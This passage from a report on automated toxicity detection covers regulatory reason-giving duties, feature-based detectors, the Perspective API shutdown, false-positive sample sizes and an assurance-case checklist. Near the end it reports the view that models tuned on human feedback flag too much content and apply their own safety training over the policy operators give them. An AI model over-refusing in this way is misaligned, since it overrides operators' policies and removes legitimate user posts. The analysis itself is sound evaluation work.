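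The wording closest to a case for interpretable detectors is in Ofcom's 2025 draft for some of these measures, where Ofcom asked for outputs "explainable to the extent necessary to support meaningful human judgement and accountability". The draft covered fraud, child sexual abuse, grooming and the encouragement of suicide. In SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), the lawyer Graham Smith objects that the draft did not specify an acceptable level of false positives or a minimum share of flags for human review. Two similar services could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same detector, and users could not predict which posts would be removed.

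Ofcom has gone further on terrorism and child abuse, where it can require a service to use accredited technology. In May 2026 it advised the government on minimum accuracy standards. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom backed accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing. Under the implementation timetable from Ofcom (2023), updated in July 2026, the largest services are due to publish their first transparency reports in 2027.

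### Feature traces as reasons

A feature trace records which feature fired, on which token and how strongly. If a detector removes a comment that calls another user "a worthless parasite", the trace might read "feature 20,417, layer 18, token 6, strength 7.3", with the label "insults aimed at a person".

Article 17 requires the platform to tell the user which rule the comment broke and why, what facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to contest the decision. The statement must be clear and as specific as is reasonably possible. To meet this standard, the platform might tell the user that the comment called someone a worthless parasite, that rule 3 bans insults aimed at other users, that software found and removed the comment, and that the user has six months to complain. The trace gives the location of the insult and perhaps a description of it, but not the rule or the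 reason the rule covers this comment.

The trace arguably belongs in the statement anyway, because if software made the decision alone, the feature's firing is one of the facts the platform relied on. But the feature's label is only an interpretation, and a wrong label would put a false reason in the statement.

A removal can be wrong even when the feature's label is correct. A feature for a slur can fire on a gay man's joke about himself, and the trace will correctly show a slur. His complaint would be about how he used the word, which the trace doesn't show.

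A platform can also meet Article 17 with a black-box classifier if a moderator reads the post and writes the reason, or if a language model drafts the reason from the rule and the post and a person checks it. Help Net Security reports research in which reasons of this kind made decisions more consistent and gave users a better basis for contesting them. So the duty to give reasons is a weak argument for choosing interpretable features over a black-box classifier.

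The argument is stronger for audits. Very large platforms have to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms when regulators ask. A platform with a feature-based detector could hand over the selected features, the weight of each feature and the passages that activate it. An auditor could look for features tied to the names of social groups, switch one off and recompute a month of decisions to see which posts would have stayed up. With a linear probe, the auditor could only change the input and see how the score changes.

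The rewriting test by Dugan and colleagues suggests that publishing the same list would make evasion easier. The act allows very large platforms to leave information out of public audit reports if publishing it would create significant security vulnerabilities, as long as regulators receive the full version.

### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw will switch off Perspective API on 31 December 2026. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no direct help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The paper reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and describes the drawbacks of depending on a tool that someone else controls.

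Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a log of changes, which is the most serious problem for anyone who has to report error rates. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a widely used toxicity ranking.

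*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found no announcement that would explain such severe differences. Some methods for making models less toxic looked much better after rescoring, while others hardly changed. A platform could not correct such uneven changes just by moving its threshold. If it removed every comment that scored above 0.7, an update like this could change which comments it removed without anyone there deciding on the change.

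Users also could not tell from the published documentation that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text. An insult at the end of a long comment therefore had no effect on the score. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but its annotators could label a comment toxic for either reason alone.

*Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic. In another study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders could measure these gaps but could not tell whether they came from the annotators, the instructions or the training texts.

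Hartmann and colleagues caution that the failures in their own case are unusually well documented, because Jigsaw published model cards, training data and tests for bias. Closed competitors may be worse, but outsiders cannot check whether they are.

This is less of a problem for an internal detector on a downloaded model, because the platform keeps the weights and nobody else can retrain or withdraw them. However, a business that relies on detectors inside a provider's closed model faces the same risk as Perspective's customers.

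Keeping the weights also does not correct errors in the training labels. Härle and colleagues trained their toxicity feature on Perspective scores, so it inherits the service's errors, and after December nobody can use Perspective to score new texts for retraining. Hartmann and colleagues describe a broader form of this problem, in which researchers used Perspective both to label training data and to grade the models trained on it, so models scored better if they copied the service's mistakes.

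Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A platform that uses Perspective can save its scores for a sample of the platform's own posts before the end of the month, then have people judge the posts where a replacement disagrees. The saved scores help in planning a switch because they record what the old system did, but they are no substitute for human labels.

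They judge that no available classifier has both fixed, citable versions and a clear statement of what it measures and where that stops applying. Detoxify, an open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so uses the same definition of toxicity. Guard models that accept a written policy let operators define toxicity themselves, but operators seldom track prompt versions.

### How many texts a false positive rate needs

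Suppose a platform runs a detector on $n$ harmless posts and sees no false alarms. The true false positive rate $f$ need not be zero, because a rare error may simply not have occurred. The chance of a clean result is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

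A platform that tests its detector on 3,000 harmless posts and gets no false alarms can claim a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. With 500 posts, it can claim only that the rate is at most 0.6%. *Qwen-Scope* used 500 clean texts per language, so even a test with no false alarms could not have supported a claim of 0.1% for a single language.

If false alarms do occur, the platform needs more texts to support the same claim. These figures are approximate.

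| False alarms found | Harmless posts needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

A good detector can easily fail the smallest test, which allows no false alarms in 3,000 harmless posts. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of passing. Testing 10,500 harmless posts and allowing up to five false alarms raises that chance to about 57%. The platform should fix the sample size in advance, because adding posts until the result looks good makes the bound invalid.

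The bound covers only the kind of text in the sample. A claim about German needs 3,000 harmless German posts, and a claim about posts that mention Muslims needs 3,000 harmless posts that mention Muslims. Covering all 24 official EU languages takes 72,000 posts. If the true false-alarm rate were just above 0.1% in every language, there would still be about a 71% chance that at least one language passed. To be 95% confident in all 24 claims together, the platform needs roughly 6,200 posts per language, or 148,000 in total.

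A platform can count a detector's false alarms by labelling only the flagged posts, since an unflagged post cannot be a false alarm. Suppose it draws 10,000 posts at random, 1% of them toxic, and its detector has 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The detector flags about 80 toxic posts and 10 harmless ones, so reviewers need to judge only about 90 posts. They should see these mixed with unflagged posts, without knowing which are which, so that the flag does not influence them.

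Measuring recall takes far more work, because the missed posts are among the 9,910 unflagged ones. If the platform read them all, it would have about 100 toxic posts, including those the detector flagged. If the detector had caught 80 of the 100, its true recall could be between about 71% and 87%. The platform can read fewer posts by sampling more heavily from unflagged posts with high scores and correcting for this when it calculates recall.

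The calculation is valid only if the posts are a random sample from the platform and nobody used them to choose features or set the threshold. Copies of the same message add little more evidence than a single post. The labels must also be correct, which is hard to ensure at such low rates. If annotators wrongly call one harmless post in 500 toxic, that error rate alone is twice the rate the platform wants to prove. The platform therefore has to decide before the test whose judgment counts.

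### Positions on language models in moderation

In 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took public comments on using language models for moderation. One comment, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, came from CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism. CyberWell accepts that language models could handle more posts, explain decisions better and leave people more time for difficult cases. It is concerned about context, including coded language, jokes and disclaimers meant to evade moderation, and about inconsistent treatment of accounts with large followings.

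One of its examples is an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust, in which a juice box emoji stands for Jews because the words sound alike. A feature search on ordinary abuse would probably miss this, since the emoji nearly always refers to drinks. A moderator can add the coded meaning to a written policy in one sentence, though the model still has to distinguish this use from a harmless one. An internal detector could also use context by running the language model on the whole thread but pooling features only over the new post. Pooling over the whole thread would count an earlier commenter's insult against the person replying.

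*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) argues that vendors of tools that detect child abuse images, grooming or self-harm should publish model cards. These are short documents on a model's intended use, performance and limits, which Mitchell helped to introduce in 2019. Vendors of these tools rarely publish them, so buyers cannot see error rates by age, gender, skin tone or region, or even what kind of method a vendor uses. The researchers write that teams then set thresholds badly, send the wrong cases to reviewers, or abandon useful tools.

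Their evidence is mostly their own experience, and many of the tools they discuss classify images, but the argument also applies to toxicity detectors. A card for a feature-based detector could list each feature with its label and how well that label predicts when the feature fires. A buyer would learn more from this than from what most vendors disclose, but would still need measured error rates.

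The case for classifiers driven by a written policy comes largely from people who sell them. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) argues that moderation systems lag behind the rules when every policy change requires new labelled examples. Willner co-founded Zentropi, which makes a policy-driven classifier. In about an hour, Willner built a classifier to detect requests to undress real people in photos. It worked well on the examples used to build it, but Willner had not tested it on a second dataset and expected lower accuracy there.

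Willner also thinks that most large models judge content by their own safety training instead of the policy they are given. Zentropi trained its model to avoid this. Help Net Security's summary of the survey by Kath and colleagues gives Willner's view some support, reporting that models tuned on human feedback tend to flag too much.

Willner concedes that evaluation is hard because most public benchmarks do not disclose the instructions given to raters, that very subjective rules may not work, and that performance in many languages is difficult to confirm. A platform still needs to test the detector on its own posts, and checking a policy change takes thousands of them, even if the change itself takes an hour.

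### An assurance case

An assurance case is a documented argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is good enough for a stated use. For a toxicity detector, it needs at least the following.

1. A written policy. It should define toxic language, cover quotations and reclaimed slurs, and name whose judgment settles disputes. Internal detectors make this harder to apply, because SAE features come from patterns in text and need not match any rule. Features do let the builder list which ones serve each rule and notice rules that have none.

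2. Local test data at real prevalence. The platform needs recent posts drawn at random from its own traffic and labelled under its own policy. An internal detector may need only a few hundred labelled texts to build, but it needs as many as any other detector to test. A small training set is therefore no reason to plan a small labelling budget.

3. Error rates for each language and group. Named features make group bias easier to catch before the detector goes live. Languages are more difficult, since a platform may need a different set of features for each one, with its own test.

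4. Fixed versions. The record should identify the language model, its numerical precision, the SAE, the selected features, the pooling rule and the threshold. With open weights, the platform can store all of these and reproduce any past decision. A feature-based detector does have more parts to track than a probe. The platform should also save a copy of the feature labels, since a public catalogue may change or close.

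5. Retesting after every update. Besides resetting the threshold, a team with a feature-based detector may have to repeat its search for features. This is a particular burden for a chatbot company that reads its own chatbot's activations, because other teams update the model for reasons unrelated to moderation. A separate, frozen model avoids the problem but adds computing costs. Abusive language changes too, so the platform should also retest on a schedule when nothing in the system has changed.

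6. A fallback. The platform should know what it will use if the detector fails or its false positive rate jumps. Perspective's customers had to find a replacement by a date that Jigsaw chose. A probe on the same activations is a poor fallback for a feature-based detector, because a fault in the language model would affect both. A separate classifier, already tested on the same posts, is safer, and so is a plan to send doubtful posts to people for a while.

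7. Human review. In a two-stage system, people should see some of the posts that the cheap detector cleared as well as those it flagged, since nobody otherwise learns what it misses. Ofcom's draft suggested giving priority to flags that are more likely to be wrong, and features could help to find them. For example, the platform could send every flag that rests on a single slur feature to a person, because quotations and reclaimed uses often trigger it. Reviewers may trust a label too much, so the platform should hide the labels in a random share of cases and compare the decisions.

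8. Appeals. The person who decides an appeal should judge the post against the rule, without starting from the detector's explanation. The platform should keep the trace for every removal so that it can count reversals for each feature. If users win 70 of 100 appeals against removals triggered by one feature and 10 of 100 against those triggered by another, the team knows which to examine first. A black-box classifier gives no such breakdown. But many people never appeal, so a low number of reversals is not evidence of a low false positive rate.
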